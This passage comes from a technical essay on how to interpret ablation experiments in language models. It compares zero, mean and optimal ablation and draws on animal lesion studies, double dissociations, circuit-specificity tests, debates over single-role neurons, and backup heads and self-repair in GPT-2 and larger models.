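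Bair and colleagues provide better evidence that a collapse can occur under both zero ablation and mean ablation. They tried both methods on the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −40.6% | −60.2% | −1.0% |
| Mean ablation | −36.3% | −55.4% | −1.0% |

The choice of zero as the replacement value therefore explains little of this collapse. We don't know how much spoofing remains here under mean ablation, but a lot remained in GPT-2. Li and Subramani also reran their circuit tests with mean ablation.

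The choice of zero as the replacement value may matter even less for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) overwrote weights with zeros, then with the average of the whole matrix, and the damage was nearly the same. But the average weight was already close to zero, so this control is little evidence about whether the damaged block's output was normal.

In the pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation did not separate the two groups of heads: the score fell from about 60 to about 50 for both. If zeroing does separate them, the difference has to come from the heads' average output, which mean ablation leaves in place. A network may well need that constant output from some heads, but because it is the same for every problem, it can't contain the solution to a particular one.

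Some replacements are worse than zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced neurons' activations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with their values on an alternative input that favors the wrong answer. For language neurons, accuracy fell by 19.6 points, compared with 8.5 under zero ablation. The study explains that the replacement is "not merely uninformative but actively misleading", much like the swap in the toy example. It also uses the name "counterfactual ablation", although Li and Janson's version inserts unrelated names and is fairly mild. Drops from two studies may therefore not be comparable even when the method has the same name. (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat zero, mean and resample ablation as uncalibrated doses of a single intervention.)

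The most direct test of optimal ablation by another group is less favorable to it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, used optimal ablation to search for circuits. It scored each method by how far its circuits departed from the full model's behavior, with 0 as the best score. On the names task in GPT-2, optimal ablation scored 0.30, mean ablation 0.29 and counterfactual ablation 0.03.

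This is a poor result for optimal ablation as a search tool, but it is little evidence about the share of spoofing. Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit under counterfactual ablation, which, as they note, favors circuits found the same way. In a model built to contain a known circuit, where they could score the answers directly, the order reversed, with scores of 0.78 for mean ablation, 0.77 for optimal and 0.73 for counterfactual (higher is better). They also simplified the method by fitting the constants before searching, whereas Li and Janson do both together. Their search used a linear estimate of each connection's effect, so it never measured the damage that Li and Janson compared.

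### What optimal ablation does not fix

Sometimes no constant is a harmless replacement for a. If a later unit gives one answer when a is above 10 and the opposite answer otherwise, every constant makes the model give one of those answers instead of the 50–50 prediction appropriate to missing information. Li and Janson acknowledge this limit for components that carry strong and exact information.

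They also acknowledge that a well-chosen constant might activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task, making the component look less important than it is. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since a network that kept many spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Because the constant is fitted to one set of inputs, it can also, like the mean, preserve whatever those inputs have in common.

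Optimal ablation also takes a lot of computation, and Mueller and colleagues found it too slow for their larger models. A researcher could avoid the search for an optimal value by training a network with dropout, which sets random parts to zero during training, so that zero comes to represent missing information. But that produces a different network, and dropout encourages it to spread each computation over many components, which makes localization harder.

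Optimal ablation removes only one of the rival explanations for a collapse, that the ablation fed the network a wrong value. In the example of the two components that handle a sum in sequence, replacing either one with its best constant still ruins the answer, and all of the damage comes from lost information. This shows that information the task needs passes through the component, but not where the model computed that information or whether other tasks need it too.

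### Temporary and permanent lesions

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that silencing a brain area for a few hours with a drug did more harm than destroying it in both rats and songbirds.

Researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after losing the relevant part of motor cortex. But when the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into a much smaller part of that area, the rats' performance fell sharply. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers discovered this contrast by accident. An injection damaged one rat's motor cortex, so they destroyed the region to see what would happen. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the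 lever correctly.

In zebra finches, a brain area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which helps generate the timing of the song. Silencing Nif made the birds produce something like the babble of young finches, or of adults that have lost HVC. But birds whose Nif had been destroyed sang their usual songs when they started singing again two days after surgery.

To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. HVC's activity dropped immediately and its firing pattern during song changed. Over the next three days the pattern returned, and the song recovered with it. In a simulation, HVC neurons without input from Nif often failed to reach the threshold for firing, and gradually lowering the threshold restored their firing sequence. So the birds could produce the song without Nif, but suddenly losing its input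 had disrupted HVC.

Otchy and colleagues call an area *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that a behavior needs and can't get elsewhere. They call it *permissive* if the behavior needs the area to be active at the time but doesn't need information from it. Briefly silencing either kind impairs the behavior.

Effects of this sort have a much older name, diaschisis, which is a loss of function in regions that are remote from an injury but connected to it. After some strokes, blood flow and metabolism fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum, as *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* describes. The neuropathologist Constantin von Monakow first used the term in 1902, according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis*, and held that after less severe injuries function returns as the diaschisis wears off. Frisch and Métraux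 (2025), in *One hundred years of neuropsychology*, explain how he used the idea against contemporaries who assigned functions to specific brain regions. A patient who has trouble naming things after a stroke may not have lost the naming function itself, because the stroke may have disconnected areas that naming depends on.

Recovery can mislead researchers too. In primates, both the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can trigger rapid eye movements. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, reports that destroying either one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one. An animal may therefore recover because another area has taken over, even though the destroyed area normally contributed to the behavior. Otchy and colleagues have a good argument against this explanation in their own case. Their animals regained their individual movements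 and songs without practice, which would be hard if another area had to learn the skill anew.

Silencing Nif resembles zero ablation because both suddenly remove a background input to which the next stage is adjusted. HVC adapted to the loss, but a transformer with fixed weights can't, so an ablated model stays as it was immediately after the damage. Optimal ablation replaces the missing input with the most suitable constant, without changing the next stage. A researcher could instead let the model adapt by training it briefly, but training might also teach it the skill again. Otchy and colleagues gave their animals no chance to practice for this reason.

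## Whether the damage is specific to one capability

A collapse in only one capability is much stronger evidence of localization than a collapse across many, because broken attention sinks, misleading replacement values and the loss of something every task needs should all cause general damage. When Bair and colleagues disabled five heads in Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic collapsed but general tasks hardly suffered, so the model could evidently still read questions and write answers.

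It is even stronger evidence if one lesion harms task X but spares task Y and another does the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists long treated this pattern as close to proof that X and Y depend on separate parts of the mind. They wanted the second lesion because, with only the first, X might have suffered more simply because it is harder than Y.

### Unequal difficulty

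Suppose an ablation does slight damage everywhere, so that every step of every computation fails 10% of the time. The model would still get one-step questions right 90% of the time, but it would get ten-step problems right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A researcher who tested both might report a selective loss of multi-step reasoning, although the damage was uniform. The test format can also make uniform damage look selective, because guessing scores 25% on questions with four options but almost nothing on sums where the model must produce the answer itself.

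The opposite error is possible too, because a test that the intact model can barely do won't reveal damage. In one of Li and Subramani's experiments, Gemma 2 2B answered 51% of true-or-false logic questions correctly before any ablation. A damaged model that guessed would do about as well, so the lack of a measurable deficit there is very weak evidence that the ablation did no damage.

Bair and colleagues found that performance on plain arithmetic fell further than performance on school word problems, which presumably take more steps, so difficulty is not a good explanation of their result. But many selective deficits in the literature are reported without such a comparison.

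A double dissociation addresses the problem more directly, because a single scale of general damage can't produce one, however much the tasks differ in sensitivity. Suppose a lesion does an amount d of general damage, and the scores on X and Y both fall as d rises, possibly at very different rates. If lesion 1 leaves X lower than lesion 2 does, lesion 1 must have done more damage. If lesion 1 also leaves Y higher than lesion 2 does, it must have done less, which is a contradiction. A double dissociation still doesn't show that X and Y have separate locations, because two lesions can do different kinds of damage without either one hitting the place where a task is carried out.

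### Double dissociations without modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, demonstrated this with a small neural network that mapped a word's spelling to its meaning. Feed-forward connections carried information from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections looped back to clean up a rough first answer. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, they therefore made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly hurt abstract words, while damage to the recurrent ones mainly hurt concrete words.

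The same network handled both abstract and concrete words, which differed only in how much they relied on each set of connections. The standard reasoning would wrongly infer a separate module for each kind of word. The lesions did reveal a real difference between the two sets of connections. That difference supports the claim that a part contributes more to one capability than to another, but not the claim that it alone carries the capability.

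The deficits also varied a lot from one lesion to the next. Random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, built a network with a single mechanism and still found apparent double dissociations. They explain these dissociations as the two tails of a bell curve.

Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 random lesions in a network with no division of labor, and the difference between the damage to X and the damage to Y has a standard deviation of 10 points. About one lesion will hurt X by at least 30 points more than Y, and about one will do the reverse. If the researcher reports those two together, they will look like a textbook double dissociation. Testing the same two lesions on new questions may not expose the mistake, because the imbalance can be a stable effect of those particular lesions. The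 researcher has to compare each lesion's imbalance with the spread of imbalances across many random lesions of the same size.

This matters for any study that finds its components by searching. A matched control usually shows that the chosen heads do more damage than random heads, but the claim of specificity is about the difference between tasks, so that difference needs a control as well. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, make a similar complaint about the whole field. Even causal analyses, they write, can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. (The salmon is from a 2009 brain-imaging study, in which standard statistics without a correction for multiple comparisons found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.)

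The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation can't generally be relied on to reveal cognitive structure, but he thinks particular deficits can count against particular theories. For instance, some patients can read familiar words but not made-up ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading. Similarly, a selective deficit after ablation is informative to the extent that someone has worked out which specific alternatives would not have produced it.

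### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested lesioning on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor family behind the Apple I and the Atari game console, and treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

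Of the chip's 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Because some stopped only one game, a researcher could claim to have found one transistor specific to Donkey Kong and another specific to Space Invaders, with a clean double dissociation between them.

Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, and the ones that one game needs are unlikely to be the same ones that other games need. The game isn't stored in the processor, which reads the program from memory one instruction at a time. The selective failures probably occurred because one game used an operation during startup that the other two didn't.

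The simulation had no noise, each lesion removed exactly one part, and the deficit was confined to one of the three games. The label "specific to Donkey Kong" was still a mistake, because it meant only that Space Invaders and Pitfall did not need the transistor, and a fourth game might have needed it.

Specificity therefore depends on the comparison tasks. If ablating some heads ruins arithmetic but spares history questions and translation, the heads could be specific to arithmetic or could serve anything that involves digits or exact copying. Researchers can separate these possibilities by adding tasks that share one ingredient with arithmetic, such as copying long numbers or sorting dates. Jonas and Kording also suggest testing a simpler behavior. They think the lesions might have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation.

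### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani ran a much larger test of specificity on language models, using five models and six tasks. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the names task that Li and Janson used, multiple-choice questions about the color of an object in a passage, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions.

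For each task, they looked for a circuit in four steps.

1. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with a corrupted version that has a different answer, such as another sum.
2. They estimated how much each component matters to the answer. The estimate multiplies the change in the component's activation between the two prompts by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the correct answer's log-probability is to that activation.
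3. For each prompt, they kept the top 10% of components.
4. They defined the task's circuit as the components that made this list for at least half of the prompts.

They did this with two attribution methods that compute the gradient differently. EAP-IG averages it over five points between the corrupted and the clean prompt, and RelP uses modified rules for passing credit back through the layers. They also did it at two scales, using either whole attention heads and MLP blocks or single MLP neurons as the units. Then they set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

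Their necessity score is the extra accuracy lost compared with a matched control, as a share of intact accuracy. It says nothing about other tasks, so they added a specificity gap. Let D(A, B) be the fall in accuracy on task A, in percentage points, after ablating the circuit for task B. Then

specificity gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B

The gap is near zero if losing its own circuit hurts a task no more than losing another task's circuit.

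This measure is well chosen because averaging it over the six tasks largely avoids the problem of task difficulty. Suppose D(A, B) were simply t + s, where t depends on how fragile task A is and s on how severe the lesion to B's circuit is. Then t cancels within each task, and every s is added and subtracted in equal amounts across the six tasks, so the average gap is exactly zero. A clearly positive average means that ablating a task's own circuit is especially damaging to that task. This extends the logic of a double dissociation to six tasks.

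| | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks pass the necessity test, easily under EAP-IG and narrowly under RelP, but they are hardly specific to one capability. Ablating the circuit for addition hurts performance on science questions about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions does. The average gap of 5.4 points under RelP comes mostly from the two Gemma models, where the gap was about 13 points. It was close to zero in the other three models.

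The choice of replacement value doesn't explain this, because the accuracy drops under zero ablation and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at 0.80 or more for neurons. Broken attention sinks are also an unlikely explanation. Li and Subramani calculated the mean separately for each prompt position, which should preserve the nearly constant massive activation at the first token.

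The composition of the circuits explains more. MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the units in Llama-3.2-3B, but EAP-IG put all 28 of them among the top 10% for a typical addition prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, it put about 24 of the 26 blocks in the addition circuit and no heads. Ablating "the addition circuit" then means switching off nearly every MLP block in the model, and few tasks of any kind would survive that. When lesions are this severe, scores can bottom out whichever circuit the researcher removes, and the gap shrinks toward zero even if some of the components are specialized. (The necessity scores have a related weakness. With only two MLP blocks left outside the circuit, Gemma has no control set of the same size and type.)

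So the result is strong evidence against treating these particular circuits as the location of a task, but only moderate evidence that heads and blocks are unspecialized. Li and Subramani tested for specialization by comparing pairs of circuits. Using only components that appeared for all 1,000 prompts, they ablated the components that two tasks share separately from those exclusive to each. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared components did the most harm, and ablating the exclusive ones harmed other tasks about as much as their own.

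Addition was the exception. Ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. A 25% loss is still substantial, but the gap is large and agrees with the selective loss of arithmetic that Bair and colleagues found using a different method and mostly different models. Arithmetic may be more localized than most of what a language model does. If so, its frequent use as a test case will make localization look more common than it is.

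### Specific neurons that change from prompt to prompt

At the level of neurons, the gaps of 27 to 29 points are large. But a task's circuit contains only about 4% of the neurons that matter for a typical prompt. Most of the neurons that matter therefore change from one sum to the next, and very few matter for every prompt.

In the names task, ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few more interpretable parts. Zeroing the 256 features that most prompts share left accuracy at 100%. But zeroing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features encode the prompt's template and that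 different features pick out the name each time.

This also raises doubt about the other tasks, because each has its own wording and answer format. Neurons that respond to the format would activate across a task's prompts and look specific to the task, even if they did none of the calculation. A simple check would be to ask for the same sums in different words.

The two attribution methods also find different circuits for the same task. Their scores for the same prompt had a rank correlation of only 0.36. At the level of heads and blocks, their circuits for the same task shared 23% of the components in either circuit, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Two quite different sets of components can both pass a test of necessity, which makes it hard to believe that either set is the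 only place where the model does the task.

Li and Subramani suggest that the sharing may be a strength of the models rather than a failure of the method. Training may favor general-purpose operations that many tasks can use, which could help a model generalize to new tasks. Of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head was an attention sink, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Retrieving the relevant word is part of solving each problem, so these two heads contribute directly to all six tasks. The study covers only small models and tasks with short answers, so larger models might divide their work differently.

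### Graded and performance-matched lesions

When a lesion is so severe that every score falls to its minimum, the obvious remedy is a smaller lesion. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain why using a smaller lesion matters in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, although they did not use one.

Cui and colleagues used six models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters to predict the brain activity of 112 people, who were scanned while listening to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. They found the parameters that were important for all three languages and set the top 1% of them to zero. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60%. They describe these parameters as a shared core that the prediction depends on.

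But the same lesion raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that damaged has lost nearly all its capabilities, so we would expect it to predict brain activity poorly. Cui and colleagues compared the lesion with a random one, which was much less harmful. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't fully rule out general corruption, and propose two further controls.

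In a graded lesion, the researcher removes 0.1% of the chosen parameters, then 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, and plots the target score against a measure of general performance. If the parameters are specific to the target, the target score should fall well before general performance does. If both fall together from the smallest removal, the damage is general. Some collapses are too sudden for this method, like the one Qin and colleagues saw when they masked a third neuron. A researcher can then scale the activations down gradually instead of removing more units.

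A performance-matched lesion holds overall damage constant while changing which parameters go. The usual control matches the number of components, but a random set of the same number often does almost no harm, so the comparison is between a badly damaged model and a healthy one. The researcher should enlarge the random lesion until general performance is equally poor, and then compare the target scores. These numbers are invented:

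| Ablation | Perplexity | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80% |
| 50 chosen neurons | 14 | 20% |
| 50 random neurons | 10 | 79% |
| 5,000 random neurons | 14 | 25% |

The chosen neurons seem to account for a 59-point drop in the mathematics score when compared with 50 random neurons, but only 5 points when compared with a lesion that does equal general damage. If the score after that matched lesion had been 70% instead of 25%, the specific effect would have been 50 points, and the case for specialization would be good. A matched lesion would be useless at a perplexity of 3.8 million, so the researcher has to reduce the dose first.

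The milder lesions in Cui and colleagues' study are more convincing, because general damage would not produce the pattern of results. In one Mistral model, removing parameters that were important mainly for English reduced the prediction of brain activity most in English listeners, and the French and Chinese lesions likewise had their largest effects in French and Chinese listeners. The English lesion also affected French listeners more than Chinese listeners, and the French lesion affected English listeners more than Chinese listeners.

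A damaged model's mistakes can also show whether the damage is specific. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of China, and it gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. They then zeroed a group of sparse-autoencoder features that represent China. The most likely answers became Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin, which are still capitals but of the wrong countries. When they instead zeroed the features for "capital city", the likeliest words included "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", so the ablation had removed the relation but not the country.

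This is far more informative than a fall in accuracy, which would have been nearly total in both cases. General damage gives no reason to expect a model to name the capital of Spain. Two choices in the method make the effect look somewhat more specific than it is. Deng and colleagues discarded every feature that is active on more than 1% of ordinary text, which excluded shared machinery from the start. For the country questions, they also chose feature groups partly because ablating them changed the answer in this orderly way. But the groups still worked with differently worded prompts, so the pattern isn't just a product of that selection.

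### Neurons with one main role

Neuron circuits were more specific than circuits of heads and blocks, and several researchers argued in late 2026 that this difference has a systematic cause. The usual view had been that single neurons are poor units of study because of superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. If that is right, ablating a neuron removes an arbitrary mixture of concepts and should rarely damage only one capability.

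Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this view in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He divides each neuron into two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% more have two related jobs. He calls the idea a working hypothesis and says the exact figure depends on what counts as one job.

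In a follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have either a single function or one that dominates causally, though some have several unrelated functions. To test their written descriptions of neurons, they ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have undone. The experiment tests an account of what a neuron's output is, whereas an ordinary ablation shows only that the model needs that output.

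In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. This differs from Cammarata's claim, because a neuron could add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in the next. Ablating the neuron over a whole test set would remove both.

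*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. The 90% figure deserves caution because it comes from early audits with adjustable thresholds. The broader claim that neurons are reasonable units has better support. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Li and Subramani's results for Gemma 2 2B also support the claim, since the average specificity gaps were similar for neurons (29.7% of intact accuracy) and features (28.3%), although the feature circuits had about a tenth as many units.

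If most neurons do have one main role, the results of ablating them are easier to interpret, because the damage is less likely to come from losing an unrelated function of the same neuron. Researchers would still have to ablate the two poles separately, since each could have its own function and setting a neuron to zero removes both.

But a component with a single, intelligible role can still serve more than one capability. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John", both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who ablated the neuron and tested only computer security might conclude that it stores knowledge of hacking tools. That conclusion would be as wrong as the one about the Donkey Kong transistor.

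A capability also involves many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to hold its loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. (The reply does not yet test the 90% estimate.) Even if each of those neurons had a single role, lesioning a few dozen could remove only a small part of what the model uses to produce one token.

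Assigning a neuron a single role would be most useful for predicting what ablating it will damage. If a neuron's role is to add "John", ablating it should hurt questions whose answer is John, whatever their subject, and should spare questions about hacking tools and the Bible that have other answers. A researcher can write down these predictions before running the ablation. Confirming them is a much harder test than finding some task that suffers and some others that don't.

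## Backup parts, sufficiency and incomplete circuits

Every error described so far makes a component look more important than it is. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because another component may be able to perform the same function.

Suppose component C gives the right output if either A or B works. Ablating either one alone changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who ablates components one at a time will conclude that neither A nor B matters, even though the behavior requires at least one of them.

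Backups also make a surviving score weaker evidence that the capability is elsewhere. In the invented example from the first section, the score survived with probability 0.05 if the capability was in the ablated heads and 0.4 if it wasn't. A surviving score would lower the researcher's belief that the capability is in those heads from 10% to about 1%. If backups are common enough to raise the 0.05 to 0.3, it would lower that belief only to about 8%.

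### Corrupting and restoring

Researchers can detect an either-or arrangement by testing in two directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain. The tests use two prompts with different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in" (clean) and "The Louvre is in" (corrupted). To corrupt a component, researchers run the clean prompt but replace the component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the model stops answering "Rome", the clean activation was necessary. To restore a component, they run the corrupted prompt but insert the component's clean activation. If the model now answers "Rome", that activation was sufficient.

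| Role of A | Corrupting A in a clean run | Restoring A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| A does the job alone | breaks the behavior | restores the behavior |
| The model needs both A and B | breaks the behavior | no effect |
| Either A or B is enough | no effect | restores the behavior |
| A is irrelevant | no effect | no effect |

Corrupting one component at a time identifies both A and B when the model needs both, but neither when either is enough. Restoring one component at a time in a corrupted run identifies both when either is enough, but misses them when the model needs both.

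Restoring one component can recover a behavior that also depends on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behavior, but only restoring the neuron brings it back. The neuron's clean activation already includes the head's effect, so restoring the neuron restores that effect too. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream after the last layer always recovers the right answer, which is no evidence of where the model computed it.

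Like mean and resample ablation, both tests detect only what differs between the inputs. For example, patching between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads won't find the components that make the model answer with a country.

### The names circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known backups in a real model are in GPT-2 small, where they help with the names task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model prefers the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

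They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Five of the classes carry out a simple procedure:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, send the same signal by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the next heads' attention away from "John".
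3. Name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers. Wang and colleagues report that the backups don't normally move the name to the output but take on this role when a researcher knocks out the regular name movers.

Some evidence about what name movers do comes from methods other than ablation. Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For the three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

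Yet ablating the three name movers does surprisingly little damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the margin between the two names' logits, the raw scores a model converts into probabilities. Ablating all three heads lowered the margin by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

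The MLP blocks follow a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues could knock out any single block after the first without hurting task performance much, but when they knocked out all of these blocks together, the model couldn't do the task. Their circuit covers only attention heads, so it doesn't explain what the MLP blocks contribute.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit:

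- A circuit is faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model.
- It is complete if it contains every component that the model uses for the task.
- It is minimal if it contains no irrelevant components.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests what a circuit can do by mean-ablating every head outside it. The averages come from sentences with three unrelated names, because averages from the task's own sentences would preserve the information that one name occurs twice. Faithfulness is therefore a test of sufficiency, but a lenient one because all the MLP blocks stay on.

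A faithful circuit can still omit a backup component. In the either-or example, a circuit that contains only A does the task perfectly. A completeness test removes the same components from the circuit and from the whole model, then compares the results. With A removed, the circuit fails but the whole model still works through B, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

Minimality tests have to allow for backups too. If a circuit contains both A and its backup B, removing only B changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant unless the researcher removes A first.

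The circuit that Wang and colleagues found did much better on these criteria than a naive circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. It is one of the most detailed accounts of any behavior in a language model, and it covers a task that a three-step rule can solve. A circuit for a broader capability is likely to have larger gaps.

### Self-repair in larger models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found behavior similar to GPT-2's backups in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Training with dropout might still have produced GPT-2's backups, but it can't explain such behavior in general.

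One study measured each layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts by its direct and total effects. The direct effect was how much the layer's output added to the most likely token's logit when passed through the model's own final conversion to logits. The total effect was how far that logit fell when the layer's output was replaced with its outputs from other prompts. This ablation should lower the logit by at least the direct effect, because it removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it lowered the logit by less.

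Two responses in later layers explain the difference. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks that normally push down the most likely token also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that directly adds 10 points to the logit would lower it by only about 3. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice.

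McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two responses with a toy model in which the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Here u is the input, and the first component simply passes it on, so x = u in the intact model. There are two simple ways for a later component f to make y insensitive to the loss of x:

- In erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0.
- In self-repair, f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise, so y is always u.

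Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged whether another component takes over from x or, as in erasure, f was already canceling x. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model has a backup for the ablated component.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and the full range of text models see in pretraining. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and later components sometimes overcorrected, adding back more than the head had contributed.

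They traced part of the repair to neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is ablated. Another part comes from the rescaling step and requires no backup component. If ablating a head lowers the residual stream's root mean square by 10%, rescaling enlarges every remaining contribution by about 11%, including any that favor the right answer.

*GIM* (2025) describes another form of self-repair, which occurs within attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so removing one position's score shifts its weight to the others. Suppose two positions hold the same name and a head divides its attention equally between them. If a researcher removes either score, the other position gets all the attention and the output stays the same. Both scores then look unimportant, although the head gets all its information from these two positions.

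### Finding backups after removing the main heads

If a backup does nothing at all in the intact model, no test of one component at a time in that model can find it. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small construction. Let q be 1 while the main component works and 0 after its removal, and let a be the backup's activation, which is normally 1. The model's logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q)a] · w

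where w is the push toward the right answer. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of a, so ablating the backup has no effect. A small change to a has no effect either, so methods based on gradients miss the backup too. After q drops to 0, the bracket equals a, and the right answer depends entirely on the backup.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore compares two states of the model. Given a main set of components S, the score of another component u is

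score(u) = (effect of ablating u after removing S) − (effect of ablating u in the intact model)

The "effect" is the size of the change in the model's logits, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. A component scores about zero if it is irrelevant or matters equally in both states. A backup should score high.

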